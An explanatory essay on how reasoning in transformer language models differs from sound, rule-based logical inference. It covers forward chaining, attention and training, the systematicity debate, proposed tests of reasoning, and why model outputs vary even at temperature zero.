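# How reasoning in neural networks differs from deterministic logical computation

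## What is logical computation, and what does a neural network do instead?

Logical computation derives conclusions from premises by rules that someone fixed in advance. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers, called weights, that training has gradually adjusted. Both run on the same sort of computer, and both can answer a question such as "if it is raining and freezing, is the road icy?" The difference in method affects how far a user can rely on the answer when the question is longer or takes an unfamiliar form.

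For much of the history of artificial intelligence, machine reasoning was rule-based. A typical example is Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s. A Prolog program is a list of logical statements, and running it means searching for a proof. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, are now used to answer many of the questions that people once wrote such programs to answer.

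### Derivations and what they guarantee

The most familiar rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". It depends only on the form of the statements, so P and Q can stand for any statements. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so if both premises are true, Q must be true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* entry defines a derivation as an ordered sequence of statements, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier ones. Anybody can check a derivation line by line without knowing what the statements are about. A derivation can also be much shorter than a truth table, which tests an argument by listing every combination of true and false for its parts. For one of the encyclopedia's examples, which has six simple statements, the table needs 64 rows and 1,408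 entries, while the derivation of the same conclusion takes 18 lines.

Logicians want a system of rules to be sound and complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) entry calls an argument valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A system is sound if it derives only valid arguments, so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is complete if it derives every valid argument. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. If someone gives a sound system the premise that it is raining on a dry day, the system can derive false conclusions from it.

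### Three facts and two rules

Forward chaining is a simple way to automate this. The program starts from known facts and keeps applying rules until nothing new follows. Suppose a road authority has three facts: there is rain, there is frost, and it is dark. It also has two rules:

- Rule 1: if the road is icy and it is dark, the bridge is closed.
- Rule 2: if there is rain and there is frost, the road is icy.

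To determine whether the bridge is closed, the program keeps a collection of established statements, which starts empty. It repeatedly searches for a rule whose conditions are all in the collection and whose conclusion is not, then adds that conclusion. A fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so the program can add it immediately.

| Step | What the program does | Collection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
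| 1 | Adds the first fact | rain |
| 2 | Adds the second fact | rain, frost |
| 3 | Adds the third fact | rain, frost, dark |
| 4 | Tries Rule 1: "icy" is missing, so the rule does not apply | rain, frost, dark |
| 5 | Tries Rule 2: "rain" and "frost" are both present | rain, frost, dark, icy |
| 6 | Tries Rule 1 again: "icy" and "dark" are both present | rain, frost, dark, icy, closed |
| 7 | Finds no rule with anything left to add, and stops | rain, frost, dark, icy, closed |

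Steps 1 to 3, 5 and 6 form a derivation of the answer that the bridge is closed. Without the fact "dark", the program would have stopped after adding "icy" and reported that it could not prove the bridge closed. If the program took the facts in another order, it would end with the same collection. Replacing "rain" and "frost" with meaningless letters would not change the answer either.

*Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, proves that this procedure is sound and complete. For soundness, suppose that every fact and rule is true but a false statement gets into the collection, and take the first one that does. The rule that added it depended only on statements already in the collection, which were all true. A rule with true conditions and a false conclusion is false, which contradicts the assumption. For completeness,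 consider a world in which the statements in the collection when the program stops are true and all others are false. Every rule holds in that world, because any rule that failed would have had something left to add. A statement that follows from the facts and rules must be true in every world where they hold, including this one, so it is already in the collection. The program is also quick, because it uses each rule at most once.

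These guarantees cover a restricted language, in which every rule has the form "if all of these, then that" (a definite clause, which is a type of Horn clause). They also depend on how the program searches. Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describes Prolog engines and theorem provers as deterministic systems that guarantee soundness and completeness under well-defined logical frameworks. This slightly overstates what Prolog guarantees in practice. Prolog works backward from the question, and *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a five-line example in which a backward search can loop forever between "a if b" and "b if a" and never reach the proof that exists. Such a program may never produce an answer, although any answer it does produce is correct.

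Barua also points out that somebody has to write the facts and rules in exact form, and that the system cannot handle a case they don't cover or a sentence it cannot parse. A language model accepts the road authority's problem however the authority words it.

### The same problem in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Suppose a user types the bridge problem in ordinary English, ending with "Is the bridge closed?"

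The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, set during training. The network then works only with these vectors and information about each token's position. No part of the input is marked as a fact, a rule or a question. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, add such marks when they train small transformers on logic problems, so that the network has less parsing to do. An ordinary language model has to work out from the wording that "if" introduces a condition.

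The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each position and adds it to that position's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers have added to it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head (a layer has many, working side by side) computes three smaller vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is

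hₜ = softmax( qₜ · k / √d ) · v

Here qₜ is the query at position t, k and v are the keys and values at all positions up to t, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while scores of 10 and 0 become about 0.99995 and 0.00005. In exact mathematics, a weight can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so attention can approximate a yes-or-no choice while still computing a blend of the values.

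Some attention heads do have recognisable functions. The same paper describes heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that attend almost entirely to the current token while the model works on a logic problem, and others that follow a span of text as the model copies it.

The second part of each layer is a feed-forward network. It takes the vector at each position, multiplies it by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. It moves no information between positions.

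After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the bridge problem, illustrative probabilities might be 0.96 for "Yes", 0.03 for "No" and very little for everything else. This completes one forward pass. Separate software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token.

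Unlike the forward-chaining program, the network is affected by the order of the sentences. In most language models attention looks only backward, so the network has no access to Rule 2, which comes later, while it processes Rule 1. Vompa and Tammet let attention run in both directions within the problem statement. In their 8-layer networks, this raised the accuracy of immediate answers by about 8 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of 7 points, on problems from a generator they had not used in training.

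### Where the weights come from

The weights start out random, and developers set them by training the network on text rather than by hand. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, compared with about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

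That penalty does not measure validity. Text contains a lot of good reasoning, and a network that learns modus ponens will predict such text better, so training pushes the network towards the rule. But it pushes just as readily towards anything else that helps prediction, including common fallacies and the fact that frost and closed bridges often appear in the same paragraph.

For reasoning models, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. This adds a standard of correctness to training, but it usually applies only to the final answer, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

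### The level of arithmetic and the level of inference

A neural network can be described by the operations the computer carries out or, at a higher level, by the reasoning those operations produce. People sometimes confuse these two levels when they argue that a network must be logical because it runs on a computer, which follows exact rules, or that it cannot be logical because it only multiplies matrices.

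The hardware carries out the network's multiplications and additions by fixed rules, which are the same whether the text is a proof or a recipe. The forward-chaining program also has an explicit rule of inference, modus ponens, in the line of code that adds a conclusion once its conditions are in the collection. A transformer's code has no such line. If a network reliably infers "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", it does so because of the weights it learned in training.

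Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, directly compared hand-set and trained weights in the same network architecture. They used BERT, a 2018 transformer that classifies text rather than writing it, and problems much like the bridge example that needed up to six steps. They first set the weights by hand so that the first layer put the text into a suitable format and each later layer carried out one round of forward chaining. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained a network with the same architecture on a large set of randomly generated problems. It scored 95.5% on six-step problems from the same generator, but 57.3% on six-step problems from a second generator that sampled the same range of possible problems differently.

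The same arithmetic can therefore implement an exact rule of inference or something that only resembles one, depending on the weights. The hand-built version shows that matrix multiplication can implement logic. High test accuracy does not prove that a network has learned the rule, as the trained version shows. BERT is small and old by current standards, so the experiment is limited evidence about what today's models have learned, but the distinction between a network's arithmetic and the rule it implements applies to networks of any size.

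*Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) suggests one way to picture how the two levels relate. If every attention weight were exactly 0 or 1, attention would form the graph of a proof, with a line from each piece of evidence to the prediction it supports. Real weights fall in between, so the network would be performing a kind of approximate implication. The paper proposes this idea for future work and does not test it.

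A network's reasoning can be approximate in more than one way. The network may give Q a probability of 0.98 where logic gives certainty. It may also apply the rule almost perfectly to most inputs but fail on others, perhaps because of the wording or the number of distracting facts. The second kind of failure is harder to anticipate because no document lists the cases the learned rule covers.

### Chain of thought

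A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform. Language models can partly get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before its answer and can read back as it continues. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step problems, calls this "explicit reasoning". It uses "implicit reasoning" for steps that take place entirely within the network's internal activations, the numbers that it computes along the way.

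On the bridge problem, a model might first write "There is rain and frost, so the road is icy." That sentence becomes part of the input, so when the model comes to Rule 1, its attention heads can pick up "icy" directly from the text. No single forward pass has to both establish that the road is icy and apply Rule 1. Pan and colleagues describe research that found heads specialised for carrying interim results forward from the model's own earlier output. To produce "Step 5", for example, such a head attends to "Step 4".

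This closely resembles the growing collection in the forward-chaining program, but a language model can add any sentence that has some probability, while the program can add a statement only when a rule allows it. Once the model has added a false sentence, later passes process it in the same way as a true one.

### Tools for looking inside

No one wrote the rules a network follows, so researchers have to find them by experiment. Four methods are common.

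Probing means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activations to see whether certain information can be read from them, such as whether the network represents "the road is icy" as proved. Vompa and Tammet used a variant that needs no training, applied it to every token of a problem, and compared the readings with a logic solver's answers. As they added layers, the status of the intermediate statements became easier to read, as one would expect if the network were doing something like forward chaining. But a probe alone cannot establish that the network uses the information.

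Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular component, such as an attention head. The researcher switches the component off by setting its output to zero or to an average value, then measures how much worse the network's answers get. The result can mislead if another part of the network compensates.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two nearly identical prompts, such as one with frost and one without, then copies a single internal activation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on information in that activation. The choice of prompts affects what such a study can find. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, analyses only pairs on which the model answers both versions correctly, so its results describe the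 model's successful reasoning and do not explain its failures.

An attribution graph maps the computation behind a single answer. To make one, researchers build a substitute for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, then trace how strongly each unit contributes to later units and to the output. The graph can suggest a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Because the substitute only approximates the original, researchers usually test the suggested circuit by intervening on the network itself.

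## What would count as reasoning in a learned system?

When a language model answers the bridge problem correctly, researchers disagree about whether it has reasoned. They disagree partly about what happens inside the network and partly about what the word "reasoning" requires, which cognitive scientists were already arguing about in the 1980s.

### Symbols and systematicity

In 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that symbol manipulation is the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything intelligent, including a person, must be a symbol system, and that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, could be intelligent. On this view, the forward-chaining program does a small amount of real reasoning, and a neural network reasons only if it manipulates symbols too.

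Programs built on this idea ran into the frame problem. In his essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen loosely describes this as the difficulty of picking out the few conclusions that matter from all those a program could draw about an action. For example, closing a bridge changes the traffic on nearby roads but not its height, and a rule-based program needs some way to tell which facts it doesn't need to update.

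Meanwhile, researchers known as connectionists had begun to model thought with neural networks. The best-known objection to their work starts from the observation that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property systematicity and argued that it needs an explanation, which symbols provide. If a thought is built from the parts "John", "loves" and "Mary", anyone who has the parts and can combine them can have both thoughts.

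The same goes for inference. "Mary went to the store" is part of "John went to the store and Mary went to the store". A rule that takes any statement of the form "A and B" and returns B will therefore work for every pair of statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could learn to go from "A and B" to A. But it would typically do so because the two statements had occurred together in training, and nothing in its design would make it treat a new pair the same way.

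They also considered the obvious repair of labeling each person with a role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This fails when the network also has to represent "Bill hates Sally", because the combined set has the same six labels as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific labels, such as "agent of loving Mary", would separate the two cases, but the network would then need roughly as many labels as there are sentences.

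Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a network can implement any computer program, including one that processes symbols, but that the program then explains the thinking and the network is only the machinery that runs it. The BERT network whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand fits this description, because forward chaining explains its answers and its matrices carry out the forward chaining.

### Connectionist replies

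The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without containing symbols. In his scheme, each word has a vector (the filler) and each grammatical role has another. The network multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which gives their tensor product, and then adds together the tensor products for all the words.

Take a small example that leaves out the verb. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the agent role (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). The two sentences then give these grids of numbers:

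| Sentence | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Multiplying a grid by the agent vector returns the first column, which identifies the agent. With longer and less tidy role vectors, each word is spread across the whole grid. The network can still recover each word if no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

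This shows that vectors can carry the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but not that an ordinary network will develop it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that Smolensky himself accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that a symbolic system is systematic by default, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity from its designer.

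Other connectionists questioned whether people are as systematic as the argument assumes. According to Lampinen, adults who learn something new may agree with the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested both replies experimentally. They taught 25 people an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or operations on them. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. Participants saw 14 example instructions, which stayed on the screen, then had to work out 10 new ones. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, so the test was the first time participants had to combine it with the operations.

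Lake and Baroni then trained a small standard transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 practice episodes. Each episode used a different randomly generated language, so the network couldn't rely on memorised word meanings and had to learn how to work them out from examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes this method, called meta-learning, as giving a network the incentive and the opportunity to practise generalising. The weights stayed fixed during the test.

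People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5% and 77.8%. Lake and Baroni trained this network to reproduce typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match less striking. When they took the most probable answer each time, the network from their best training run got everything right.

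The method also worked on SCAN, an existing test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the training data include the word "jump" only on its own. A transformer with ordinary training failed on 99.27% of commands that combined "jump" with other words, while one with meta-learning failed on 0.22%. But on another version, which required longer outputs than the training data contained, the meta-learning network failed every time. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not practised.

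Goodale and Mascarenhas found tighter limits than this. They gave the version of the network trained only on correct answers 100 randomly generated instructions in the test language, trying each one with every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. For one type of instruction, with the examples in a fixed order, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. It could learn a word meaning "repeat N times" when N was between two and eight, the range of output lengths in its training, but not when N was one or nine.

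Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, although they strongly suspect that people would do better. The network is also tiny compared with a large language model. Their results are good evidence that this training method did not produce a general rule, but weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also raised an objection that better scores would not remove. They asked why there are no minds that can think "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A network that happens to handle both sentences does not answer that question. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) suggests that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would. Such a method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, while a single systematic network would not, since they never denied that one could exist.

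### Retrieval, hybrids and simulated reasoning

Since the arrival of large language models, the argument has shifted to written reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was one of several researchers with differing views whom the journalist John Pavlus interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He said that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has learned from a huge number of worked solutions and combines pieces that resemble them. The chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a good answer more likely, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory.

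Kambhampati's main argument is that describing one's own reasoning step by step before giving a solution is much harder than guessing the solution, and he sees no reason why training on text would teach a model to do it. His account would also explain why models have improved most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check results and reward correct ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a position paper from his group criticizes treating models' step-by-step text as human-like thought, calling this a kind of "cargo cult" thinking.

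Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and he pointed to the published chain of thought behind its proof about the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that the model solved in May 2026. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, so outsiders cannot use it to check his claim. The proof itself is stronger evidence against Kambhampati's view, because nobody had solved the problem before and the model could not have retrieved the solution. It could still have retrieved the pieces and combined them in a new way, but mathematicians do that too, and "approximate retrieval" rules out less if it is broad enough to include this. The idea is most useful as a prediction that accuracy will fall as problems become less like the training data.

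Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, argues that networks need explicit symbols. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", and his *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* cites a recent review of reasoning failures as evidence that the problem remains. He favours hybrid systems, which combine a network with a program that follows rules. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), networks learn well from messy data but are unreliable beyond it, while symbolic systems can apply general knowledge to new situations but struggle with anything hard to define.

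In a 2023 paper, Marcus and the computer scientist Doug Lenat gave an example that resembles the problem of labels and roles. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question into a formal language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it made the date the thing touching the object. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so we can infer little about current models from this error.

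Lampinen draws the opposite lesson from recent progress in mathematics. In 2024, a system from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by working in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold. The later system did better without the strict symbolic structure, although the underlying models had also changed.

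Lampinen thinks people are not natural symbol processors either. In his view, they learn with effort to use symbols as external tools, such as written equations, and gradually internalise an approximation of them. He taught people some elementary group theory, a branch of algebra, through worked examples, and then asked them about the general rules. Their answers were close to chance. If he is right, a model that writes out equations or calls a proof checker works much as a mathematician does. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that people have a systematic ability that tiredness or limited memory sometimes hides. But Lake and Baroni's participants had all the examples in front of them and still got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so limited memory cannot be the whole explanation.

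Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and argue that reasoning does not require understanding. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, which they think can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, but unlike a parrot, it can also use what it has written to correct itself and reach a new result. They concede that the process is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, but they point out that most people also rely on habits and shortcuts whose principles they could not explain. Their definition depends heavily on the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity", because without it a pocket calculator would also count as reasoning.

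### Four tests

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. The positions above disagree about the word, but each implies something that an experiment can measure:

- **New cases:** the system reaches correct conclusions on problems unlike those it was trained on.
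- **Form over content:** its conclusions depend on the structure of an argument and not on what the argument is about.
- **Causal steps:** its intermediate results affect its answer.
- **Proportionate errors:** it does not become much less accurate on a large problem than its accuracy on small ones would predict.

New cases are the natural test of Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis, but the test has to be large enough to rule out memorisation. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which a system could handle perfectly by storing all four, without grasping how they are built. People pass the test of new cases imperfectly, as Lake and Baroni's figures show. Passing it is necessary for reasoning in almost any sense, but it isn't sufficient, because a calculator also correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before.

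The requirement that reasoning depend on form rather than content comes from logic, where modus ponens works for any P and Q. The strict version tests formal deduction, and people often fail it. Lampinen argues that people and language models mix content into their logical reasoning in similar ways. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn did not portray human thought as supremely logical, and they allowed that mental processes might preserve plausibility rather than truth. A fairer, weaker version requires that the answer stay the same when something plainly irrelevant changes, such as a name or a colour. Lake and Baroni's network failed this weaker test when the new colour was yellow.

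Requiring that the intermediate steps cause the conclusion comes closest to testing reasoning as a process. If someone deletes "the road is icy" from the forward-chaining program's collection and stops the program from deriving it again, the program can no longer conclude that the bridge is closed. People pass this test when they work through a sum on paper, but perhaps not when they reach a judgement at once and explain it afterwards. Exact programs also pass, so the test can distinguish reasoning from guessing but not from computation.

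A step can affect a system's answer without describing how the system reached it. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* reports a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University in which a person solves a problem at a blackboard but loses their memory every ten seconds and can leave only one word each time. The words help the person reach the solution but do not record the thinking between them.

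Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that arithmetic errors inserted into a chain of thought reduced accuracy far more in small models than in large ones. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes. A model that still gets the right answer may have corrected the error, or it may not have used that step.

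Judging whether a system's errors are proportionate requires a baseline. If a system carries out each step correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. With a step accuracy of 99%, that is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. An exact program has a step accuracy of 100%, so its accuracy doesn't fall. People's accuracy does fall, for example when they multiply long numbers in their heads, but we don't conclude that they cannot reason. Falling accuracy alone therefore shows only that a system is not an exact computer. A fall much steeper than pⁿ suggests that the method that worked on small problems doesn't carry over to large ones.

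Whether a test measures reasoning also depends on the problem. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that applying a fixed transformation to a string of letters is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between options and backtracking from mistakes. By that standard, a long puzzle with a known procedure mainly tests whether a model can execute the procedure. This is one reason researchers still dispute a 2025 Apple study that reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on such puzzles.

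## Is a neural network's output deterministic?

A procedure is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The calculation inside a neural network can be deterministic, but most language models then choose each token partly at random, and the servers that run them add some variation. Engineers can remove both kinds of variation, which makes a model's answers repeatable but not necessarily logical.

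### Determinism, rules and soundness

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define a language model as deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same random-number state produce scores that match bit for bit at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They point out that a system can meet this definition and still produce the wrong output.

Determinism, following stated rules, and soundness are different properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a program infers "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q". Given the premises that the bridge closes whenever the road is icy and that the bridge is closed, it will always conclude that the road is icy, even when the bridge is closed for repairs. This program is deterministic and follows a rule, but it is unsound because true premises can lead it to a false conclusion.

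A network can also give the same wrong answer every time, so making its output repeatable does not make it correct. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with random choice switched off. On a sample of questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the model got 50% wrong and declined to answer another 11%.

The Miller-Rabin primality test, by contrast, uses randomness but has a proven limit on how often it fails. To test an odd number n, the program first writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. It then picks a random number a below n, called the base, and finds the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. It squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly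 not prime.

For n = 25, n − 1 = 2³ × 3. Base 2 gives the remainders 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is not prime. Base 7 gives 18 and then 24, so 25 passes the test even though it equals 5 × 5. Four of the 24 bases (1, 7, 18 and 24) give this wrong result. Mathematicians have proved that, for any odd number that is not prime, at most a quarter of the bases give the wrong result. The chance that such a number passes with 20 independently chosen bases is therefore at most 1 in 4²⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

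This bound holds for every number anyone might test. A language model's 99% score on a benchmark is an average over the questions, so the model may still fail every time on a particular one. Repeating the question helps with errors that vary between attempts, but not with a consistent mistake.

| System | Deterministic? | Follows stated rules of inference? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
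| Program that infers "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miller-Rabin test | No | Yes | "Not prime" is always correct; "prime" has a proven error bound |
| Language model that always picks the top token | In principle | No | No |
| Language model that picks tokens at random | No | No | No |

### Temperature

Users can often control how random a language model's choices are through a setting called temperature. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token with score zᵢ gets the probability

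pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that on the bridge problem the network gives "Yes" a score of 2, "No" a score of 1 and "Perhaps" a score of 0, and that we can ignore all other tokens.

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

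At a temperature of 1, the model would tell about one user in four that the bridge is open, and at 0.1 it would tell almost none. But temperature never changes which token has the highest score, so if that token were "No", lowering the temperature would make the wrong answer more likely.

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero because it would divide by zero. Software instead treats that setting as an instruction to choose the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Random choices are also repeatable if the random-number generator starts from the same value, called a seed, each time.

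Some commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message stating that only a temperature of 1 is supported. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores the temperature a user requests.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding should always produce the same text from the same prompt. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add numbers.

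Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, the order of an addition can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The usual format keeps about 16 significant digits, and 10²⁰ has 21 digits before the decimal point. So in the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

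Language models usually run in less precise formats, where this happens with ordinary numbers. One common format, BF16, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their total is just large enough for the final result to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the result rounds back down to 1 each time.

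A network computes sums with thousands of terms, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, divide this work among many cores. A common explanation, shared by Yuan and colleagues, is that the order of addition depends on how the chip happens to schedule its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause of varying outputs. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results.

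It argues that the change is in the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together to save time. When there are many requests, each core can add up all the terms for its own share of the results. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum between cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't control who else is using it.

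Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the runs produce different tokens, each continues from its own text, so their outputs can become even more different.

### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the output of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, varies for the same prompt. It submitted "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct.

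Changing the hardware or batch size can change a model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, but under 2 points for a model of similar size that does not write a long chain of thought. A long chain of thought contains more places where two tokens are nearly tied and either could be chosen. The competition has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

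When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, the variation on AIME disappeared. Greater precision makes the rounding differences too small to change most choices, but it does not remove them, and a few answers on the larger tests still varied.

### Making a server repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, the new attention code always divides its sums into blocks of a fixed size, however many cores are free. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

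The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software.

Developers adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, later the same month. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%. The Chinese company DeepSeek built such operations into its V4 model from the start, and its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal.

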